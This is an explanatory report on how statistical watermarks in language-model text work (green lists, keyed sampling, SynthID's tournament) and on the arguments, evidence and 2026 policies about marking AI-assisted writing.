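# Watermarking AI text and protecting assisted writing: the arguments, the evidence and the policies

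## How text watermarks work and what counts as assisted writing

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words a language model picks. Readers cannot see it, but anyone with a secret value called the key can test a passage for it and estimate how likely it is that the model helped produce the text. AI companies embed watermarks so that teachers, editors and regulators can recognise machine-written text. The watermarks also end up in text that people wrote themselves and then had a model correct, rephrase or translate, and much of the argument over watermarking concerns these writers.

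A researcher might draft a paper in English, her second language, ask a chatbot to make the English more natural, read the result and submit it. The study and the argument are her own. If the journal's watermark detector reports that a model was probably involved, the report is correct, but an editor would be wrong to conclude that a model wrote the paper. This example is hypothetical, and nobody has published figures on how common such cases are. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) found few reported error rates for text that a person wrote and a model then edited.

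Whether her paper would set off the detector at all depends on how the mark gets into the text.

### How a model picks the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns those scores into probabilities. A sampling program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text.

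Raschka (2026) explains Claude's watermark using the opening "The weather today is cold and". The next word could be grey (probability 0.50), overcast (0.30), gloomy (0.15) or cloudy (0.05), and a reader would accept any of them. If the model continued this opening many times, it would write "grey" about half the time.

A watermark uses that slack, and entropy measures how much of it the model has in choosing the next token. The weather example has an entropy of about 1.65 bits, while four equally likely words would have 2. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which the entropy is close to zero because only "Mathematica" is right. That leaves almost no slack for a watermark to use. The same is true of much computer code, and of any model whose operator has set the "temperature" to zero, which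 makes it take the most likely token every time.

### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, set out the method that most later work measures itself against. It changes the odds just before each draw:

1. The program takes the previous token and hashes it, which means scrambling it into a number by a fixed recipe.
2. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the whole vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The green share is γ (gamma), often one half.
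3. The program adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token and recomputes the probabilities.
4. It draws the next token from the new probabilities. That token then seeds a fresh split for the one after it.

Suppose the split after "and" puts "overcast" and "cloudy" on the green list, with δ = 2. The chance of "overcast" rises from 30% to about 68%, and "grey" falls from 50% to about 15%. After a different preceding word, "grey" might be on the green list instead. The boost has little effect when the model is nearly certain of the next word. A red word with a probability of 99% still has about 93% after the green words are boosted. An earlier, harsher version in the same paper banned red tokens, which could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

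Detection requires neither the model nor the prompt. Whoever knows the hash function and the generator, which a company can keep secret, rebuilds the lists from the text alone and counts the green tokens. Someone who wrote without knowledge of the lists should land on green at the rate γ, by luck. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and the denominator is the standard deviation expected by chance. For a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, we would expect 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the detector counts 130, then z = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2. A score that high occurs by chance about once in 90,000 passages.

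Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the detection threshold at z > 4, which a 200-token passage passes with at least 129 green tokens. At that threshold, the false positive rate, the share of unwatermarked texts wrongly flagged, is about 3 in 100,000. In their 2023 experiments on 200-token passages in the style of news articles, watermarked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detection rate, the share of watermarked texts correctly flagged, was 98.4%. They used a small model, OPT-1.3B, and the misses were mostly passages with low entropy (highly predictable next tokens), often ones in which the model was reproducing memorised text. More capable models tend to generate lower-entropy text, so the 98.4% figure is a poor guide to what a current system would achieve.

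The false positive rate also depends on treating each token as an independent coin toss. A human text that repeats one pair of words fifty times could collect fifty green tokens from a single coincidence. The detector therefore counts each repeated phrase only once.

The null hypothesis matters more for the researcher. It is the claim that the text was produced without knowledge of the lists, and a high z leads the tester to reject it. Her polished paper does not fit that description, since a model that used the lists chose some of the words. If the detector flags it, the flag is not a false positive in the statistical sense, and the published false positive rates apply only to text written without the model. Even with a stricter threshold, a flag would not be evidence about who had the ideas.

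### Drawing the randomness from a key

The green list has an inherent drawback, because it makes the model write "overcast" more often than it otherwise would. In the autumn of 2022, a few months before the green-list paper, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out a way to avoid this while he was on leave at OpenAI. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, which he gave that November, outlines the method. It leaves the probabilities unchanged and replaces the random draw with a pseudorandom one, which uses numbers that look random to everyone except the holder of a key.

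He gave the exact rule in an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research. For each candidate token i, a keyed function takes the last few tokens and the candidate (five tokens in total in the version he had then) and returns a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The model supplies the candidate's probability pᵢ. The program picks the token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

In the weather example, suppose the key gives grey 0.60, overcast 0.90, gloomy 0.80 and cloudy 0.95. Raising each number to the power 1/p yields about 0.36, 0.70, 0.23 and 0.36, so "overcast" wins. "Cloudy" had the highest number from the key, but because its probability is 5%, that number is raised to the 20th power and would have had to be above 0.98 to win.

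To anyone without the key, words appear at exactly their original rates. If r is uniform between 0 and 1, then −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p, so picking the largest r^(1/p) is the same as picking the event that happens first. Among competing events whose rates add up to one, event i comes first with probability pᵢ. "Grey" therefore still appears half the time across all the contexts in which the model might write it.

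Without the prompt, the detector cannot compute the token probabilities, but it can still recompute r for each token in the text and add up ln(1/(1−r)). Ordinary text scores 1 per token on average. Watermarked text scores higher the more choice the model had. A token picked from two equally likely options averages 1.5, one picked from four averages about 2.1, and a token that was certain averages 1, the same as ordinary text. The surpluses above 1 add up over a long passage.

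In the AXRP interview, Aaronson described a theorem about how much text the detector needs. The required number of tokens grows with 1/(entropy)² and with the logarithm of the desired confidence. If the average entropy halves, the detector needs four times as much text, but each tenfold reduction in the error rate adds only a fixed number of tokens. In the 2022 lecture, Aaronson said the detector needs a few hundred tokens in practice, based on a prototype that the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built.

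Researchers call this kind of watermark non-distortionary because it leaves the probability of any single response unchanged and alters only the source of the randomness. Anthropic compares it to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game plays the same, but someone who knows about pi can recognise its digits in the list of moves afterwards. It takes experiments to find out whether readers notice any loss of quality in practice. The guarantee of unchanged probabilities also applies only to single responses. Nemecek and colleagues point out that, with a fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike than they would otherwise be.

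### The tournament

SynthID-Text, which Google runs in its Gemini chatbot and Anthropic adapted for Claude, belongs to the same family of methods. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a knockout competition among candidate words.

The program hashes the key and the last four tokens to produce a seed. Scoring functions use the seed to assign each word in the vocabulary a bit, 0 or 1, for each round. With three rounds, the program draws 2³ = 8 candidates from the model's own probabilities, allowing repeats, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the word with the higher bit for that round advances, with ties broken at random. The winner of the final round becomes the next token.

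Suppose the eight draws are "grey" four times, "overcast" three times and "gloomy" once. In round one, "overcast" and "gloomy" score 1 and "grey" scores 0. One pair is "grey" against "grey", so one "grey" advances despite its score. Two pairs are "grey" against "overcast", and "overcast" wins both. The last pair is "overcast" against "gloomy", and "gloomy" wins on a coin toss. In round two, "grey" and "overcast" score 1 and "gloomy" scores 0. One "overcast" beats "gloomy", and "grey" beats the other "overcast" on a coin toss. The final is "overcast" against "grey". If the third function gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" appears in the text.

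Words to which the model assigns higher probability enter the draw more often, so they win more often. Because the bits are random from one context to the next, neither word in a pair has a lasting advantage. Dathathri and colleagues show that with exactly two competitors in each match, each word's chance of winning, averaged over all seeds, equals the probability the model gave it. Matches with more competitors strengthen the watermark but distort these probabilities. The same software can run in either mode, and Google chose the non-distortionary one for Gemini. To keep whole responses undistorted as well as single tokens, the program skips the watermark and draws normally when a four-token context repeats within a response.

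To detect the watermark, the software recomputes the bits for every token and averages them. Text without the watermark averages about 0.5. In the weather example, the winner of a first-round match has an expected bit of about 0.66, because two different words meet in roughly 64% of matches and the better of two random bits is a 1 three times in four. If one word had a probability of 99%, the expected bit would be about 0.505, and the token would provide almost no evidence. Later rounds add evidence, but each adds less than the one before because every round uses up some of the available entropy. The Google team mostly used 30 rounds, with a shortcut calculation that avoids actually drawing a billion candidates.

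In Google's tests, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's rule at the same text length, most clearly where entropy was low. But its absolute detection rates are lower than the green-list figures from 2023 might suggest. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version on two open-weight models (models that anyone can download). At a false positive rate of 1%, they detected 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and between 56% and 59% at 400. They scored passages by the plain average, and the trained detector in the released software may do better. The green-list results also come from different models, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods. Still, a detector is likely to miss many watermarked passages that are only a paragraph long.

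Google's own detector allows for this by giving three possible answers: watermarked, not watermarked, or uncertain.

### Who holds the key

All of these tests require the key or its equivalent, so the company that embeds a mark decides who may look for it. Publishing the key would let any teacher check a text, but it would also let a cheat keep editing until the score dropped and let a forger put the mark on text the model never produced. For that reason, Aaronson told AXRP that protection against forgery requires secrecy. He did not then know how to build a mark that everyone could verify but only the company could insert, but Nemecek and colleagues report that researchers have since published such schemes. Without the key, outsiders find it much harder to establish even that a mark exists. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) audited Claude and was inconclusive.

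A positive result gives less information than people often assume. The published SynthID-Text scheme is "zero-bit", meaning the mark carries no message and the detector can only return a score. Other schemes are "multi-bit" and can carry a short code, such as a model version or an account number. Anthropic states that Claude's mark contains nothing about the user or the conversation. The key for Claude's mark also cannot reveal anything about text from another company's model, which would have a different key and perhaps a different method.

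Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024. Anthropic now marks text from its supported Claude models worldwide, but only approved organisations can use the detector (Anthropic, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*). OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and let API customers anywhere opt in (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*).

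### Other ways to trace a text

People often use "AI detector" for tools that have nothing to do with watermarks. Style-based detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero judge text by its wording alone. Anthropic's examples of the habits they can pick up include frequent use of the word "quietly". These tools have the large advantage of working on unmarked text without the AI company's cooperation, but their accuracy depends on how much machine prose differs from human prose, which varies with the writer and the subject. OpenAI withdrew its own style-based detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. The findings that detectors flag non-native writers too often concern style-based tools. They do not automatically apply to watermark detectors, which check only for one particular key.

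Aaronson expected that style-based detectors would have to keep catching up as models grew more human-like. By August 2026, according to *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, he was referring colleagues who suspected their students of using AI to Pangram "as a first line of defense", because Google had restricted who could test for its watermark.

Instead of watermarking, a company could keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the archive on request. Aaronson considered this in 2022 and objected mainly on privacy grounds, because the search results can reveal what other customers have been asking for. A digital fingerprint of a whole answer also no longer matches once someone copies only one of three paragraphs or changes a few words, and looser matching on snippets reveals more about other users. The search would also flag text that anyone might write, such as a list of the first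 hundred prime numbers.

Another method is signed metadata. Under the C2PA standard, a program attaches a cryptographically signed note to a file, recording which tool made or changed it. The note can hold far more detail than a watermark and identifies its signer, but it is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes and screenshots among the things that remove it. The problem is worse for prose, because people copy words out of a file, which leaves the metadata behind but carries the watermark along with the text.

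Readers cannot see any of this. A visible label, such as a line stating that AI helped to write an article, is a statement by whoever publishes the text. It can describe the help in plain terms, for example "translated from Polish with a language model, checked by the author", but nothing in the text proves it true. European law treats machine-readable marking and labels for readers as separate duties. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the labelling duty for text covers only certain published material on matters of public interest and does not apply where a responsible human editor has genuinely reviewed it.

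### From spelling correction to full generation

"Assisted writing" here means text that starts from a person's ideas or draft and that a model then corrects, rephrases, translates or extends. The table orders these kinds of help by how much of the final text the model decides, with full generation at the end for comparison.

| Kind of help | What the person supplies | What the model chooses | Room for a watermark |
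|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | Every word | Hardly anything, as most misspelt words have one right form | Almost none |
| Copy-editing | Nearly every word | Punctuation, grammar, an occasional better word | Slight |
| Rephrasing | Content, order and a first wording | Much of the wording and sentence structure | Moderate to large |
| Translation | A complete text in another language | Every word of the new version | Full |
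| Drafting from notes | Facts, claims, perhaps an outline | Wording, transitions, emphasis | Full |
| Full generation | A request | Content and wording | Full |

A chatbot asked to fix the commas usually writes the whole passage out again, token by token, but the mark in the first two rows stays faint because entropy is low. When the instruction is to change only errors, the person's own next word is close to certain at almost every position, so the key has hardly any choice to act on. Anthropic writes that the corrections in a proofread text may be too few to register, while a translation carries the mark throughout because Claude picks every word. Its support page is a little more cautious and includes proofreading among the uses whose output can carry a mark.

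The researcher's request for "more natural English" belongs in the third row, which is the hardest to judge. Her draft constrains the model less the more freely the model rewrites, and that can vary between paragraphs. Two authors who give the same instruction may get text with quite different amounts of watermark, and the one whose English was weaker will probably get more.

The table's order also doesn't reflect how much of the work is the writer's own. A novelist who has a model translate her finished book gets a fully marked text, though every character, scene and argument is hers. A student's essay carries no mark if he writes it in his own words, even if a model supplied the thesis, the outline and three supporting arguments.

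## The case for marking AI text by default

A watermark indicates that a model chose the words, regardless of who supplied the ideas. People who want AI companies to mark all their models' text think readers should have even this limited information. They want the mark on by default because anyone who wants to pass off a model's text as their own would leave an optional mark off.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI Text Watermarking Is Free And Good* (August 2026) that marking costs almost nothing and doesn't noticeably harm the text, so even a modest benefit would justify it. Others dispute the claim about harm. He calls marking "pro-social" and starts from a "high presumption that giving people more info is good". He also thinks people who use a model's writing should acknowledge it.

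Scott Aaronson has a more practical reason for marking AI text. His academic colleagues have been "begging" him for a way to find out whether their students use AI to cheat. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the EU's marking duty the broader aim of letting people tell AI-generated content from other content and check its origin. The Commission expects this to help researchers, news media and online platforms as well as ordinary readers.

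### How much text now involves a model

These arguments matter because machine-written text is now common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 24% of webpages in the August 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contained text that a model had generated or edited. Among English-only pages, the share was 33%. The overall share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. Nearly four-fifths of the growth since 2021 came from the sites with the fewest important links, such as small business sites and personal pages. On .gov and .edu sites, the share was about 6%.

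These totals are rough. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, ran one of the same detectors on pages from the same archive and flagged only 10% of English pages in July 2026. Pew counted flagged pages, whereas Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English and corrected for missed pages and false alarms. The Pew figure is also lower because it includes pages published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among pages published since then, Pew found signs of AI authorship in more than a third.

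The shares are much higher in science. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimated that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed such signs by December 2025. The estimate is based on words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared, such as "these". On its earlier trend, "these" should have appeared in 33% of abstracts that month, but it appeared in 50%. If human writing still followed that trend, 67% of abstracts would have lacked the word without models, but about a quarter of those (17/67) contained it, so models must have helped with at least 25% of abstracts. Searching whole papers for any of a large set of such words raised the estimate to 89%.

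That figure counts papers in which a model helped somewhere, perhaps with a few paragraphs. For all of 2025, the estimate was 72% for authors in countries where most people are not native English speakers and 37% for the rest. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) reports similar shares, with 54% of papers assisted in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. Almost all the astronomers who declared their use of a model said they used it for grammar, clarity or language editing.

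### Judging how far to trust a text

A reader who knows that a model took part can check for the mistakes models tend to make, such as invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 references to non-existent works in 2025. Most were scattered a few at a time through otherwise normal bibliographies, so readers could not avoid them by looking for obviously fake papers. Subfields with more estimated AI writing also had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44.

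A mark would still be a poor guide to quality. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) compares 69,209 health informatics articles and concludes that AI assistance is not simply a sign of weaker scholarship. Dolezal and colleagues, whose abstract appears in infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2026), found no statistically significant evidence that the spread of AI text makes the internet less accurate. A journal can also look up every reference, whether a person or an AI wrote it. And if nine in ten biomedical papers set off the detector, a mark would hardly help an editor decide which to check first. It would be more useful to someone reading a health page on an unfamiliar site, who has little else to judge the page by.

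The philosopher Daniel Dennett warned against "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human, in a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic* that Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. Even if people learned reliable ways to expose them, he wrote, the damage to human trust "will be enormous". Readers who cannot tell who is real may start to doubt everyone, including people who wrote every word themselves. Marking AI text would help those people only if readers could treat the absence of a mark as evidence that a person wrote the text.

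### Effort and sincerity

Some writing matters to its reader partly because it took effort. Employers on the hiring site Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. A letter written for the particular job used to suggest that the applicant was able and had taken some trouble. Economists call this a costly signal, which is informative because weaker or less interested applicants are less likely to make the effort.

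Language models remove much of the effort of tailoring a job application. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before these models, applicants on a jobs site who put in more effort sent more closely tailored applications. Among applications written with the site's AI tool, more effort went with less tailoring, though tailoring was higher on average at every level of effort. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that after the same site introduced an AI cover-letter tool, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers paid more attention to applicants' work histories.

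A watermark might restore some of the lost information. In the field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned of language-model use put more value on good letters written by people. A watermark detector would give recruiters less information, because it misses many short texts. Suppose half the applicants use a marked model to write a 400-token letter, and the detector finds 57% of those letters while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. These rates are close to what Nemecek and colleagues measured for the public version of SynthID-Text. A flagged letter would have a 98% chance of involving a model. For an unflagged letter, the chance would fall from 50% to 30%, so applicants who wrote their own letters would regain some of the credit.

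Employers may need the old signal less than this suggests. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can blur the differences between applicants or make skill easier to see, depending on the conditions. The work histories that Freelancer.com employers turned to may also be better evidence than letters were.

Peer review has no such substitute, since editors want a report from an expert who has read the paper. Pangram, which sells a style-based detector, classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, as fully AI-generated. The same detector classed none of the reviews it checked from 2022 that way. A watermark could catch a reviewer who pasted in a chatbot's report, but it might also flag one who read the paper closely and had a model polish her notes.

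Students learn from coursework by putting in the effort themselves. Mowshowitz expects that most cheats won't bother to remove a mark, and he counts it as a success if a student removes one by rewriting everything in their own words. But it is only a partial success if the essay's argument still came from the model.

### Fraud, impersonation and mass-produced comment

The EU AI Act's *Recital 133* cites the risks of manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception as reasons for the duty to mark AI output. A model lets one person write thousands of different messages for very little money. If those messages carry a mark, a platform or public agency with access to the detector can find them in bulk. To avoid detection, the sender has to pay for another model or a way to remove the mark.

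Most such messages are too short to test one at a time, but a detector can pool them. If a green-list watermark puts half the vocabulary on the list and 60% of the tokens in a campaign's comments are green, a 50-token comment has 30 green tokens, compared with 25 expected by chance. That gives z = 1.4, which is too low to show that the comment is watermarked. A hundred different comments of that length from the same account have 3,000 green tokens, compared with 2,500 expected by chance, and z rises to about 14. The platform has to know which comments belong together, and copies of one comment add no evidence.

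Dennett wanted protection closer to that of banknotes. He pointed to the EURion constellation, a pattern on most of the world's currencies that many copiers and image programs recognise and refuse to reproduce. He wanted the makers of phones, computers and televisions to install software that would recognise marked AI output and warn the user, with "horrific penalties" for disabling the marks. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a swindler can create a convincing fake person with a model that adds no mark, while a forger has to deal with the EURion pattern to copy a genuine note convincingly.

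Much of what Dennett feared also happens in conversation, where a notice at the start would do more good than a test afterwards. EU law separately requires providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Dennett's argument also gives little reason to mark the text of a researcher who has a model polish her paper, because she is a real person writing under her own name.

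### Keeping model output out of training data

The web is also a main source of training text for new language models. Visokay and colleagues warn that, in the extreme, future models could write less like people and more like earlier models. A developer could run a watermark detector over its training data and remove the flagged pages or give them less weight.

To detect each other's text, developers would have to share detectors or give each other access, because each company has its own key. The Commission wants detection tools to work together to help human readers. Its guidelines exclude source code and text that only machines will process, so cleaner training data would be a side benefit of the EU rule. Watermarks also come too late for most AI text already online, since Anthropic began marking only in August 2026.

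For this purpose, a style-based detector, which needs no mark, is the better tool for now. Its mistakes also do little harm unless they fall mostly on one kind of writer, since a developer whose detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages loses only those pages.

### What labels and style-based detectors can do instead

A visible label can tell readers more than a watermark, but voluntary labels are scarce. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 in which about 9% showed AI use. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that newspapers seldom told their readers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that academic journals' AI policies have not produced reliable disclosure either. Voluntary labels are also no use against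 fraud, since a swindler won't add one.

Style-based detectors don't depend on the writer's honesty, and institutions already use them. The organisers of NeurIPS 2026, another leading AI conference, ran Pangram on 969 position papers. It flagged AI-generated text in every passage of 273 of them (28%). Audits had put its false positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one paper on average if all 969 were human-written. Mowshowitz concedes that Pangram has one advantage over a watermark, in that it is good at not flagging human text that a model has only lightly edited.

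Watermarks have an advantage over style-based detectors when a particular person is accused of using AI. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that people are far more likely to accidentally write like Claude than to accidentally reproduce its watermark. The risk of accidentally writing like a model may grow, because people can pick up its habits from reading its text, as Holzwarth and colleagues note. A style-based detector would then need new tests to keep its reported error rate accurate. A watermark's false positive rate for text written without the model should stay the same, because the key's scores don't depend on style.

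In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated, according to Visokay and colleagues. The author denies using AI. A strong watermark match would be good evidence that a particular company's model had produced some of the wording, though not that it had invented the story. Finding no watermark would not clear the author, who could have used an unmarked model.

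The case for a watermark is strongest in disputes over coursework, peer review and similar work, where a false accusation does serious harm and the person under suspicion would have to add any label themselves. Watermarks would also be useful against bulk fraud, as long as the fraudsters use marked models. Style-based detectors are already adequate for estimating how much of the web is machine-written.

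### Why a company might not want to mark alone

Marking AI text mostly benefits people other than the customer. It helps teachers when ChatGPT's text is marked, but a student who pays for ChatGPT may prefer that nobody can tell. Suppose a tenth of customers dislike marks enough to switch. A company that marks its text alone could lose all of them to a rival. If every company marks its text, those customers can't avoid marks by switching, and teachers get a test that covers most of the market. Each company might therefore accept marking if its rivals did it too, but still refuse to go first.

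Aaronson writes that OpenAI's leaders decided against his watermark mainly because customers might dislike it and leave for a model without one, although a survey the company commissioned in 2023 found wide public support for a detection tool. He hoped California would solve this "collective-action problem" by requiring every company to mark its output, but the state limited its rule to audio and visual content.

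Google is a partial counterexample, because it has marked Gemini's text since 2024 without waiting for its competitors. But Aaronson notes that Google heavily restricted who could test for the mark, so customers had little reason to fear discovery. Anthropic met much louder opposition in August 2026. Neither Aaronson nor Mowshowitz gives figures for customers lost, so it is unclear how much a company risks by going first.

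The EU rule removes part of the problem because it requires providers to mark AI text whether or not they sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Slashdot, citing TechCrunch, lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that have committed to the code. In August, Mowshowitz told users who disliked Claude's mark that switching to ChatGPT wouldn't help, because its text would be marked too. That turned out to be true mainly in the EU. A user in Chicago can still switch from Claude to ChatGPT and get unmarked text, and people anywhere can run an open-weight model that adds no mark.

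These gaps also make the mark less useful to readers. In the job-letter example, if half the applicants who use a model choose one that doesn't mark its text, the chance that an unflagged letter involved a model rises from 30% to about 42%.

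## The case against marking everything a model touches

Anthropic marked its text before most of its rivals did. Many customers learned of it in the second week of August 2026, when a support page announced the change without explaining how the mark worked. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, mocked the omission in *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’* (2026) and at first guessed that the company would hide invisible characters in the text. By the time Anthropic described the method on 14 August, dozens of people had posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions and gave the watermark as a reason.

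Business Insider interviewed four people who had cancelled their Claude subscriptions. One of them, Arturo Villarroya, works in public policy and had a plan that costs at least $100 a month. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, reports that he feared the mark would stay on his own words after Claude had only translated them, checked the spelling or corrected the citations. He thought this could cause trouble in universities and workplaces with strict rules on AI. Rands in Repose's *No way to opt out* makes a similar complaint. The blogger wrote his new book himself, used Claude for editing and research, and was "furious".

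Other objectors had less reason to be indignant. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that some admitted they did not want clients or teachers who expected human work to find out they had used AI. Many complained about the text itself, saying that marked code would be worse. Gruber accused the company of treating words as interchangeable, as did 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All*.

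Nemecek and colleagues count thousands of participants in the online discussion and call it the largest real-world test so far of how the public responds to AI watermarking. A tool that claimed to remove the mark collected more than ten thousand stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations despite the anger, and Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* found no evidence of material losses. Google's marking of Gemini's text had drawn no comparable protest. Lilian Edwards, a legal scholar writing for CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, finds the difference strange.

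### Calculators and spellcheckers

The most careful argument against marking assistance came from James Padolsey, a developer who had built an interactive explanation of text watermarks. Gruber quotes it at length in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*. Padolsey argues that if the first calculators had left traces in their results, the thinking behind the EU law could have led to a law against hiding their use. As it is, a mental sum is "treated no differently from one produced by a calculator", and the same goes for spelling. He writes that becoming suspicious only when a tool can write a whole sentence is "a moral premium placed on difficulty itself".

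He is right about much everyday writing. Someone reading the instructions for a washing machine can judge them by whether they work, and gains nothing from knowing how hard they were to write. But readers sometimes use a text to learn about its writer, and then the difficulty of writing it is useful. A teacher wants to know whether the student can build an argument, and employers on Freelancer.com used to learn something about applicants from the effort they put into a job letter.

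Schools make the same distinction with calculators. Teachers argued over them in the 1970s, and the GCSE, the exam that English pupils take at 16, still includes a mathematics paper without them. This precedent partly supports Padolsey, because exam boards banned calculators from particular papers and never asked manufacturers to mark every calculation. A watermark is applied to everything a model writes, including text that nobody will have a reason to check.

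Supporters reply that an invigilator can see a calculator on a desk, but nobody can see what helped with an essay written at home. Markers are also poor at noticing AI writing. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, cites a University of Reading study in which 94% of exam answers written entirely by AI and submitted in real assessments went undetected.

The spellchecker is a weaker comparison. Bologa agrees that nobody calls spellchecking cheating, but notes that a language model can also suggest arguments, organise ideas and produce whole sections. A watermark doesn't have a cutoff at a whole sentence, either, since a corrected spelling leaves almost nothing to detect. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) notes that the grammar fix escapes detection because of "the maths", not because of any Anthropic policy.

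Padolsey's objection is strongest for translation and heavy rephrasing, where the model picks most of the words but the person has done most of the work. Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark* warns lawyers that a brief Claude drafted and one it only polished may carry the same type of signature. Policy Circle's *AI watermarks erase human authors twice, while claiming to protect authenticity* objects more generally that the mark puts every degree of human involvement into one category.

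Whether a watermark punishes writers depends on how readers react to it. Bologa writes that the novelist Olga Tokarczuk, a Nobel laureate, faced a fierce backlash after she described asking a chatbot how to develop an idea "beautifully", although she later explained that she uses AI only for research. Tokarczuk had volunteered the information, but a watermark could expose other writers to the same reaction before they have a chance to explain.

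Supporters reply that readers have an interest too. Aadit Sheth, of The Narrative Company, argued that readers should have a way to know if a text comes from someone's own thinking. The technology writer M.G. Siegler also thinks many readers want to know, though he is unsure whether anyone should have to tell them. A watermark is poor evidence of whose thinking is in a text, because it only shows who chose the words.

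The stigma may also fade. The Scholarly Kitchen's *We Can Now Track AI Generated Content* (2026) reports that disclosing AI use has become best practice in scholarly writing. If most authors in a field disclose it, a mark on any one paper won't embarrass its author. The software trainer John Crickett raised a more concrete risk, that a mark might weaken a copyright claim that depends on showing human input. Anthropic replies that the mark "doesn’t say anything about ownership or authorship". That describes the mark accurately, but an opponent in court could still argue otherwise.

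Padolsey also has a stake in the matter. He makes Declaude, a web app that turns AI-sounding text into plain prose, and Gruber recommends it for removing the marks.

### Honest users and deceivers

Padolsey also argues that marking risks "concentrating suspicion on ordinary and assistive users while remaining weakest against deliberate deception". Gruber agrees. He expects dishonest students and employees to run their text through a paraphrasing tool that adds no mark, which would leave honest users with the problems.

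In a hypothetical class of 100 students, 10 hand in essays that Claude wrote, and another 20 write their own and have Claude rephrase them. The detector flags every generated essay that still has its watermark and half of the rephrased ones, so at least half of the flagged essays are students' own work, rephrased by Claude.

| Cheats who remove the mark | Flagged essays | Cheats among them |
|---|---|---|
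| 8 of 10 | 12 | 2 (17%) |
| 2 of 10 | 18 | 8 (44%) |
| None | 20 | 10 (50%) |

Evasion makes the flags less useful, as Padolsey and Gruber say. But even when no cheat removes the mark, ten of the twenty flagged students wrote their own essays. A teacher who treats a flag as proof of cheating would be wrong about those ten, and making the mark harder to remove would not help. She would do better to ask each flagged student how the essay was written.

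The table also assumes that the class is allowed to use Claude to rephrase. If the rules forbid all use of a model, the 20 students have broken them and the flags are correct. Villarroya's worry about strict institutions is therefore partly a worry that they will enforce their rules. The unfairness is clearest when the rules are vague, because a student can follow them as she understood them and still have to defend herself.

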